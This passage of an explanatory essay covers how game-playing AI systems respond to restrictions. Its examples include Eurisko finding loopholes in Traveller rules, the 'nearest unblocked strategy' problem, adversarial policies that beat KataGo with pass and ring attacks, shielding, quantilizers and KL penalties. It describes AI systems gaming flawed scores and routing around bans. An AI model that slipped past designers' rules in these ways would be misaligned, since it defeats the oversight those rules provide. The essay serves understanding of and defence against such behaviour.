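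### New rules, new loopholes

In a companion paper, Lenat traces two of the fleet's tricks to one rule of thumb: if an operation involves two things, consider what happens when both are the same thing. The rule turns multiplication into squaring, and it turns a carrier and the fighter it transports into a fighter that transports itself. Eurisko's fighter carried just enough extra equipment to reach the battle, then jettisoned it.

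The second trick involved the rule that each fleet must keep part of its tonnage out of the fighting as fuel tankers. Lenat's fleet used warships as its tankers and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly allowed such swaps, but other players had made them only when they had little left except tankers.

For 1982 the organisers outlawed the self-transporting fighter, slowed the swaps and prohibited repairs, which left the unhittable ship with little purpose. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank, because a crippled ship would have made the whole fleet less agile. Sinking a damaged ship gets it out of the way, just as swapping it for a fresh one does, and the new rules slowed the swaps but still allowed the sinking.

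The rest of the new fleet looked very different. The typical ship of 1981 was slow and heavily armoured, whereas most in 1982 were very fast and had no armour. Experienced players jeered at both fleets. Eurisko did carry over more general findings, such as that a nearly extreme design usually beats both a moderate one and a completely extreme one. It used this finding to design a ship with powerful weapons and practically no defence, which led the opponent in the 1982 final to resign without firing a shot.

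Housman's draft shows how hard it was to write rules without loopholes. One proposal would have let a ship slip between two enemy ships, where only those two could fire at it. A reviewer noted that a player could then hide a huge battleship between two small fighters. Housman also reports that many players were using robot pilots to get around a limit on the number of pilots, and suggests a more specific ban on robots.

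The organisers planned further changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that a ship could drop. But banning particular designs had not stopped Eurisko from winning, so they also sought to keep it out of the tournament. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that the organisers had asked him not to compete again and had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that he agreed to stay away.

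### The nearest unblocked strategy

The organisers faced a problem that AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy". The article of that name in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, considers a system whose best option is an undesirable plan *X*. If its designers penalise *X*, the next-best option may be a very similar plan that barely avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the substitute may be just as dangerous.

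In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin. The programmers penalise this, so it considers cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, so it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin, and then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each ban blocks the plan it targets without changing what made that plan attractive.

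Banning one undesirable plan often achieves little because similar plans score almost as well. Suppose the undesirable plan scores 100, three variants of it score 98, 97 and 95, and the plan the designers want scores 60. If the designers ban the first plan, the system can switch to the second and lose only 2 points. It will choose the plan they want only after they have banned every undesirable plan that scores more than 60. If the system later becomes able to consider more plans, some new undesirable ones may also score above 60, and the designers would have to ban those too.

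Arbital sets out three conditions for this to happen. First, the system must search for whatever meets its criterion, so that it looks for another option when one is blocked. Second, the domain must be too complicated for designers to list every similar option. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square is equivalent to the centre. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Chess programmers usually can, because the rules define checkmate, so they don't have to keep banning moves that win in the wrong way.

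Traveller met all three conditions. Eurisko searched for winning fleets, it had an immense number of designs to choose from, and the rules didn't fully describe the kind of battles the organisers wanted. The results support the prediction that a ban will shift a system to another way of reaching the same end. They give less support to the claim that the system will shift to the nearest one. The self-sinking ship was a close substitute for the swap, but the unarmoured fleet of 1982 was almost the opposite of its predecessor, so a designer who watched only for near copies of a banned strategy would have missed it.

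A program can also do nothing in place of a forbidden action. An expert player told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, sometimes stopped answering a player when a filter had rejected all the honest messages it could send.

In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic point but doubted it would matter much in practice. He thought maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions one at a time looked "totally doomed", and that reasonable developers would therefore build something else. The article's author replied that other designs would probably also maximise something over a rich set of options. Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan a system may use, rather than the kinds it may not.

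### Chess without castling

The Traveller organisers changed many rules at once, so the effect of any one change is hard to trace. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind experiment that changed one rule at a time, training AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was a co-author.

One version of chess prohibited castling, a special move that takes the king toward a corner and brings a rook toward the centre in a single turn. The ban completely prevented castling, but AlphaZero still had to protect its king, and it often did so by walking the king to safety with ordinary moves. For example, White can take four turns to move the king one square sideways, advance the pawn in front of the knight's starting square, move the king behind that pawn and bring the rook across.

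AlphaZero had therefore found a substitute for castling, but it left kings exposed for longer, which gave both sides more chances to attack. Much of what human experts knew about openings also stopped applying, because it assumed that both players could castle. That was part of the appeal for Kramnik, who wanted fresher games. A designer who wanted experts to be able to foresee the play would have made that harder by removing a familiar move.

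AlphaZero learned each version from scratch, so the experiment shows what a program does when it is trained under a ban, not how an already trained program responds to a new one.

### Two bishops against a knight

Designers might avoid the problem by shrinking a game until they can examine all of it. Chess programmers have done this for positions with only a few pieces left by building endgame tablebases, databases that give the result of every such position with perfect play. The program that builds a tablebase starts from the checkmates and works backward, marking positions from which one side can force a win.

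In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, used his chess computer Belle to analyse the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Five pieces on 64 squares allow at most 64<sup>5</sup> placements, or about 1.07 billion, for each side to move, a tiny fraction of the number in chess as a whole. Experts had been studying the ending since at least 1851, when Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position near the corner in which they believed the knight's side could hold a draw.

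Every later authority had accepted their verdict, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), which announced Thompson's result in the chess endings magazine EG. EG's editor, John Roycroft, had come closest to overturning it. In 1972 he showed that the bishops could drive the defender out of the corner, but he thought the defender could probably set up the same position in another corner.

Belle showed that the bishops win from almost every position, although it can take them as many as 66 moves. In the longest wins, the defender reaches the supposedly safe corner after about 26 moves, and the bishops force him out. Roycroft had not seen the next 23 or so moves in any book, and he remarked on their "excruciating slowness and mystery". The defender repeatedly seems about to escape but never does. The laws of chess let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which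 is too few for the longest wins, so Roycroft expected that the rule would need amending.

This is a serious problem for the premise that designers can foresee what is in a small enough space. The ending had only five pieces and simple rules, but experts had studied it for 132 years and were still wrong about who wins. A computer can sometimes list everything in a space that is far too large for people to understand.

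The complete list did, however, prove that the ending is not a draw, and an engine that consults the tablebase has an answer to every reply. A designer could check a property such as "White never loses a bishop" in the same way, by testing every position. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since each additional piece multiplies the number of placements by up to 64. By 2005 programmers had completed tablebases for positions with up to six pieces, while a game begins with 32.

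### Libratus and the menu of bets

Arbital's suggestion of listing what a system may do closely resembles a technique used in poker programs. In no-limit poker, a player can bet any amount up to everything they have, which gives far too many options to analyse. Programmers therefore use action abstraction, which means solving a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. The program chooses its own bets from those sizes.

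Libratus used this method in 2017, when it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Brown and Sandholm describe the program in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. It first computed a "blueprint", a strategy for the simplified game that was detailed for the early betting rounds and approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached a later round, the program built a more detailed version of that part of the game and solved it during play. Libratus didn't use a neural network, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as based on one.

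The menu restricted Libratus but not its opponents, who could bet any amount. Earlier programs treated an unlisted bet as the nearest listed one. In an example from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), the program responds to a bet of $150 as if it were $200, and a skilled opponent can look for amounts where the difference matters. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes a better method. The program adds the actual bet to its simplified game and solves the part that follows, aiming to find a response that leaves the opponent no better off than if they had made a listed bet. The menu therefore grows during play whenever an opponent makes an unlisted bet.

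Libratus surprised the professionals with the size of its bets. Noam Brown, who built the program with Tuomas Sandholm, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that humans usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the full pot. With $100 in the pot, an adventurous player might bet $150, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional holding the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes deciding whether to call such a bet.

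A simplified case shows why such bets work. Suppose the pot is *P*, the bet is *B*, and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing. Calling wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* otherwise. If a fraction *q* of the bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when *q*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *q*)*B*, so *q* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*). To stop bluffs from making a profit, the opponent has to call a fraction *P* / (*P* + *B*) of the bets.

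| Bet into a $100 pot | Share of bets that can be bluffs | How often the opponent should call |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | 67% |
| $100 | 33% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 49.8% | 1% |

Against the largest bet, the opponent should fold almost every hand, including very good ones, even though nearly half the bets are bluffs. Real hands are less clear-cut, and a huge bet at the wrong moment loses a lot of money. Strong players had long ignored huge bets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. After the match, the professionals said they would use them more.

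The restriction allowed the bets that proved surprising. Anyone reading the menu of bets could have seen that it included very large ones, but not how often Libratus would make them or with which cards. The professionals studied the program's play and still lost, even though each evening they received a record of every hand it had held that day, which human opponents would normally keep hidden.

Allowing fewer bet sizes would have prevented this particular surprise. If Brown and Sandholm had allowed no bet larger than the pot, Libratus could never have bet $10,000 into a pot of $100. But they would have needed to know in advance which bets to remove, and the program would probably have won less.

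### Shielding

A hard ban reliably prevents the banned action. AlphaZero never castled in the version of chess without castling, and a rule against passing too early can stop the Go program KataGo from losing that way. But designers usually care more about outcomes than actions, and a series of individually harmless actions may lead to an unwanted outcome. Shielding is a method for banning an outcome.

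*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced shielding for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The designer supplies a safety rule in formal logic and a model of the environment that gives every possible result of each action. An algorithm uses these to compute which actions to block in each state.

The algorithm that builds the shield works backward, much like the program that builds a tablebase. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. Then it marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. Every unmarked state then has at least one action that is certain to lead to another unmarked state, and the shield permits only such actions. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from,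 or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

A simplified version of one of their examples involves a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it, so the shield blocks this whenever the tank holds more than 94 litres. A rule that looked only one second ahead would allow the controller to open the valve at 96 litres, since the level could rise only to 98 in that second. Three seconds of flow could then bring the total to 102 litres, overflowing the tank.

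The controller cannot make the tank overflow, regardless of how it works or how capable it is. This guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards, and it is much stronger than any assurance the soft restrictions can give.

The proof depends on the model. The model can leave out detail, but it has to include everything the environment might do that matters to the rule. If it omits a pressure surge that lets the valve deliver 3 litres per second, the shield could allow the valve to open at 94 litres, and the total could reach 103. The shield also needs accurate information about the current state, so a faulty water gauge could cause it to allow an unsafe action. The system has to start in a safe state, and every action has to pass through the shield before it takes effect. The proof would not hold if there were a second pipe that the shield didn't control.

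Often no action is completely safe, so a strict shield would block them all. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues instead calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation within a limited number of steps, and block those much riskier than the safest one available. Their method can be used in more situations but gives up the absolute guarantee. Small risks also add up over many decisions. If each decision carries an independent 1 percent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 decisions is about 63 percent.

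Even a perfect shield enforces only the rule it is given. The Traveller organisers enforced their rules without trouble, and Eurisko's fleets were legal in both years. Similarly, the water tank's shield would not stop a controller from letting the tank run dry, because its rule covers only overflowing.

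## How opponents exploit what an engine overlooks

An engine that obeys every rule and limit can still lose to an opponent that steers it into positions it misjudges. Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo this way once, with move 78. Researchers have since trained programs that beat KataGo this way in almost every game, although KataGo is far stronger than any human and the attacking programs lose to amateurs.

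### Training an opponent against a fixed target

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program they call an adversary to beat the strongest KataGo network of the time. KataGo did not change during the training, so it could not learn to correct any weakness the adversary found.

The training resembled AlphaZero's, but the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, whereas an ordinary engine uses its own.

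Suppose a trap wins if KataGo makes a certain blunder and loses otherwise. Minimax gives the trap a value of −1, because a good opponent would avoid the blunder. If KataGo's network gives the blunder a probability of 0.9, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the adversary tries to set it.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It began with random settings and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first faced early versions, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

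### The ban on early passing

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, every stone stays on the board, and a player scores the empty points in an area they surround only if it contains no enemy stones.

The first adversary took a small corner and left stones that a human would have considered dead in KataGo's much larger area. When both players passed, the game ended and the adversary won with the points from its corner, because the stones it had left kept KataGo's area from counting. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo had trained under the same rules used in these games, although the trick looks like a technicality.

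Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. This hard restriction weakened the program only slightly. Without search, the modified version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the modified version.

The researchers repeated the training against the modified KataGo, and the new adversary won in a completely different way. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but continues to predict a win long after the position is lost. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

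This adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits (roughly equivalent to simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, roughly a hundred times as much as training the first adversary.

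The same adversary also won 97.3 percent of games against the unmodified KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the ban had not created the new weakness. The first round of training had found the easier of the two weaknesses. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, except that the second attack was nothing like the first.

### Why it matters that amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Its wins must therefore come from mistakes peculiar to KataGo and similar programs. If it had also beaten strong humans, its wins might only have shown that Wang and colleagues had found a way to train a good Go program with less compute. Its strategy is an exploit, unlike move 37, which human players could adopt against each other.

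Ratings don't reveal this kind of weakness. By the Elo formula, an amateur rated 2,000 points below KataGo would score about one point in 100,000 games against it, and a weaker player would score even less. The adversary is weaker than the amateur, but it beats KataGo in nearly every game.

The exploit is also simple enough for a person to learn. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. Other players have beaten several other engines with the same idea. The adversary itself won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, since it was still predicting KataGo's moves.

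Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had found this weakness before. The adversary that found it used only 600 search visits per move, and more search did not help it. As with AlphaZero, a small search repeated over many training games was enough to find a strategy that experts had missed.

### Three defences

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new network limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

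In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later results of Wu's defence and two of their own. By May 2024, the amount of this special training KataGo had received had more than doubled, and it included examples from two newer attacks. A further adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring, still won 56 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move.

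One of the two newer attacks, the "gift attack," didn't need a ring. Its adversary got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper searches.

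For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo and training an adversary. The final KataGo network lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary, trained against that final network, won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information mainly from neighbouring points and so might have had difficulty following a ring around the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to professional strength through self-play, but an adversary adapted to it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

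A mixture of the two designs did better on a narrower test. In *ResTNet* (2024), presented at a conference in 2025 as *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Wu, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on human games and tested them from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.44 percent of games against the convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the mixed one. However, they used the existing adversary and did not train a new one against the mixed network, so the result doesn't show how well that network would resist a new attack. Tseng and colleagues' defended networks also did well against old attacks.

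Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computation, but none of the three defences withstands a newly trained adversary. A human would see the ring attacks as minor variations on one idea, all equally easy to answer. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a much larger collection of attacks, which would require a way to find attacks with less computation. In their nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

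### Where the defence stands in 2026

In a podcast conversation that the website Go Magic published as an article in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of these positions correctly, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". The danger to a ring depends on how many empty points each group touches, which of those points they share, and what other fights are nearby, so no list of examples can cover every combination.

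Wu thinks the mistake comes from a rule of thumb that works almost everywhere else. A group in Go survives if it has two real eyes. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the opponent can then cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a ring-shaped group, those stones may still be connected around the other side of the ring, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Humans make this mistake too, but usually learn the exception from a few examples.

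KataGo has since begun using transformer networks. On its website, the project announced the first official release to support them in July 2026 and the first transformers in its main training run in August. The website describes them as stronger and more efficient but doesn't mention ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable to these attacks, so the new design alone is unlikely to fix the weakness.

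### How much search helps

Searching deeper or with a larger budget usually made KataGo harder to exploit. The table compares the same adversary's results against the same network at two search budgets. The December 2023 figures come from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The last row shows another adversary, which Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round network with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train that network.

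| Network under attack | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

Limiting an engine's search to make it safer may therefore make it easier to exploit. In the last row, an attack that almost never works against 4,096 visits usually works against 512. The effect is even clearer with the passing trick, which won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search but only 15 percent when KataGo searched with eight visits. A slower version of the adversary, which simulated KataGo's search as well as its network, raised the win rate at eight visits to 88 percent.

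More search has made KataGo harder to beat, but so far it hasn't removed the weakness. The adversary won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, 41 of 50 at a million visits, and 36 of 50 at 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The difference between the last two results is small enough to be chance, but the drop from 97.3 percent is not. These figures may overstate the protection that search gives, because the adversary chose its moves as if KataGo were not searching at all. Simulating such large searches would have taken too much computation.

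Search has trouble correcting this mistake because the same network judges the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring as safe until just before its capture, a line that stops earlier will be scored as good for KataGo. One reader discussing *Beyond the Board* on LessWrong suspected something like the horizon effect in the gift attack and in the attack from the table's last row. KataGo's developer replied that the last-row attack was still a ring attack. The two explanations are compatible, since a search that misjudges a ring could also stop before the loss appears.

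Removing legal actions can also create weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs in small games, including simplified forms of poker, against an adversary that could delete some of their options. Deleting actions the adversary chose did more harm than deleting actions at random, and the ratio rose from 2.2 in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8 in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the programs recover. A designer would not choose a ban to do as much damage as possible, but these results suggest that the harm from a ban depends more on which decisions it affects than on how many actions it removes.

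### Blind spots in Nim

A program can have such blind spots even in a game with a known solution. Nim is played with heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning method is to write each heap in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are written 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns contain an odd number of 1s, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes every column even. The opponent's next move changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make every column even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps restoring them takes the last counter.

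In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They could check its evaluations exactly because the binary rule gives the winner of every position.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions the value network judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
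| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also hardly better than chance at choosing the best move. The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose before levelling off, so someone who tracked only that rating would have seen progress without learning how poorly the network chose moves.

The obstacle was the binary rule, not the number of positions. An ordinary computer could list all 645,120 and work out the winner of each, as chess programmers do for endgames. Under the binary rule, changing a single counter can reverse the result, and a player who can't see one heap may learn nothing from the rest about who is winning. In chess and Go, seeing part of the board usually gives at least a hint of who is winning.

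The experiment was small compared with KataGo. The opening position with seven heaps has 49 legal moves, so 100 simulations can visit each move only about twice. A bigger network or search might do better. Zhou and Riis tried other settings with little success, and they expect programs of this kind to fail before they reach ten heaps. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the study, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

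Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion does not need to be an expert if it can steer every game into familiar positions. KataGo is nearly a champion against ordinary opponents, but its adversaries steer the game into positions where it would need to be an expert.

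A similar gap appeared in a chess game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. White had a forced mate in five, but Leela's policy network ranked another first move higher, and its search still hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional alpha-beta engine would typically find it almost at once, because it doesn't rely on a network to decide which moves to prioritize.

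## Keeping choices close to human behaviour

A shield can guarantee that a system never breaks a particular rule, but the designer has to know which rule to write. A designer who can't list the dangers in advance may still trust some source of behaviour, such as the play of human experts. They can make that behaviour the reference policy and limit how far the system departs from it when trying to improve. This guarantee is weaker than a shield's, but it also covers harms nobody has thought of.

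### Picking the best of *n* samples

The simplest way to keep choices close to human behaviour is to draw *n* samples from the reference policy, score them, and use the highest-scoring one. For example, a network that imitates human chess players could propose ten moves, and an evaluation function could choose among them.

Suppose the reference policy produces some outcome with probability *p*. The system can choose that outcome only if it turns up among the samples, and the chance of this is

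1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ *np*

An outcome can therefore become at most *n* times as likely as it is under the reference, however high it scores, and an outcome the reference never produces stays impossible. The same limits apply to a class of outcomes, such as all moves that lose the queen, and the designer doesn't need to know which outcomes are in the class.

This limit would suppress good unexpected strategies as well as disastrous ones. Google estimated that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 with a probability of one in 10,000. By that estimate, a program that sampled ten moves from a perfect model of human play and chose the best would have played it at most once in 1,000 tries.

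A second measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, describes how far the whole pattern of choices has moved. It takes the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its reference probability, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outcomes the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Since no ratio exceeds *n*, the divergence can't exceed log *n*.

The limit is actually lower, because only the highest-scoring outcomes come close to the full factor of *n*. Let *u* be the fraction of the reference's outcomes that score no higher than the chosen one. The best sample falls below a given *u* only if all *n* samples do, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>. The chosen outcome is therefore *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely as under the reference. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so the average logarithm of this ratio is

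log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For ten samples, the formula gives 1.40 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If the reference is a fair coin and the score favours heads, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 tosses.

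*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The rarest has a reference probability of 0.5 percent and a true value of only 0.10, but a flawed score rates it highest. Samples from the reference average a true value of 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight samples raises the average to 0.68, and the flawed output is chosen 3.9 percent of the time, just under the limit of 4 percent (eight times its reference probability). With 4,096 samples, the system almost always chooses the flawed output, and the average falls to 0.10.

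Wahi also moves the flaw to the most common output, which has a reference probability of 50 percent and a true value of zero. Best-of-two sampling then picks this output 75 percent of the time, and the average true value drops from 0.31 to 0.18. The limit of twice the reference probability protects only against outputs that the reference rarely produces. It offers no protection here because twice 50 percent is 100 percent.

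### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a related method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring options that together make up a fraction *q* of the reference's probability. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference.

Each option that survives becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the reference. This limit is ten times the harm when *q* = 0.1 and a hundred times when *q* = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system asked to reduce cancer rates, which could perversely do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximiser would adopt this plan if it scored highest, but a quantilizer would rarely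 do so, because humans would hardly ever propose it.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and a best-of-ten system have the same limit, but the quantilizer chooses higher-scoring options on average. Its choice always comes from the top tenth and on average outscores 95 percent of the reference's options. The best of ten samples outscores 91 percent on average, and 35 percent of the time none of the ten is in the top tenth. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy for a given limit on harm.

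*Another view of quantilizers*, a post on the method, justifies picking at random instead of taking the option with the best score by assuming that the score is accurate only on average under the reference. Suppose the score overestimates options by 0.01 on average. The whole error could come from a single option that has probability 0.0001 and scores 100 points too high. A maximiser would choose that option, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 1,000 times.

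Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, on three control tasks with flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned. In another, a pinball game, the ball could score indefinitely while trapped between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a failure. In all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw, and the quantilizers did better than these systems.

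The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the tasks, and only the strictest one, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat it in the hopping task. The restriction prevented the exploits, but a designer could usually have done as well by copying the humans. Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms, because a quantilizer may discard the most valuable demonstrations.

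### How the guarantee wears away

These limits apply to a single choice. If a system picks the best of ten samples at every step, the factors multiply, so a course of action can become 10 times as likely after one step and 100 times as likely after two. If its reference probability is one in a million, the limit gives no protection after six steps, since 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.000001 = 1. With two samples per step, the protection runs out after 20 steps, half the length of Shannon's typical chess game.

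A course of action can be very rare among people even if no single step looks unusual. Suppose one person in ten would take each of the six steps, independently of the others, so that one in a million would take all six. If each step scores in the top tenth of the options, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always takes it and so always completes the course. A best-of-ten system takes each step with probability 0.65 and completes all six about 7.6 percent of the time, which is 76,000 times the human rate.

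Choosing among complete plans avoids the problem. If the system samples ten whole six-step plans and picks the best, its chance of picking the dangerous one is at most 1 in 100,000. But this makes the system much weaker, because it compares only ten plans instead of improving every step. It also needs a reference policy for whole plans, and would have to either stick to its chosen plan or include its responses to events in the plan.

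*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends Taylor's method to problems with many steps and a finite number of states. Its algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The number of states can still be enormous, as in chess.

### A penalty for leaving the reference

Designers more often use a soft restriction, which lets the system choose freely but charges it for moving away from the reference. The system maximises

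expected value − *λ* × KL divergence from the reference

A larger *λ* keeps it closer. The best policy balances the two terms for every option, which means that the logarithm of each option's new probability equals the logarithm of its reference probability plus value/*λ*, up to a constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Removing the logarithms gives the rule

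probability ∝ reference probability × exp(value/*λ*)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief. The reference is the starting belief about which option to choose, and the value acts as evidence. Enough evidence can overcome a very low starting probability, but not a probability of zero.

Suppose one move has a reference probability of 0.5 and is certain to lose (value 0), while another has a reference probability of 0.001 and is certain to win (value 1). The table shows how often the system chooses the winning move when it picks one of these two.

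| *λ* | Factor in favour of the rare move | How often the system chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

Lowering *λ* from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a move the system usually avoids into one it nearly always makes. If all values lie between 0 and 1, no option becomes more than exp(1/*λ*) times as likely as it is under the reference. Choosing the best of ten samples limits that factor to ten, and *λ* would have to be at least 0.43 to guarantee the same limit.

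A small KL divergence doesn't ensure that the system exploits its score less. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference picks each of three outputs a third of the time. None has any real value, but the second receives the maximum score. A policy that picks the first output 70 percent of the time and the others 15 percent each has a divergence of 0.280 nats but exploits the flaw less than the reference does. Another policy exploits it more, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats, because it picks the second output 40 percent of the time.

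Limiting the divergence limits how much worse the exploitation can become. If the score overrates each output by between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.1. At 2 nats this bound reaches 1, which is the largest increase possible at any divergence.

### Close to an imitator, far from a human

The reference is usually a network trained to imitate people, so a system can stay close to the network without staying close to human behaviour. Suppose humans never take a certain action, but the network gives it a probability of 1 percent. The network is still a good model of humans by the usual training measure, with an error of 0.01 nats. A system that copies the network exactly has a divergence of 0 from it but an infinite divergence from humans, because it sometimes takes an action that humans never take.

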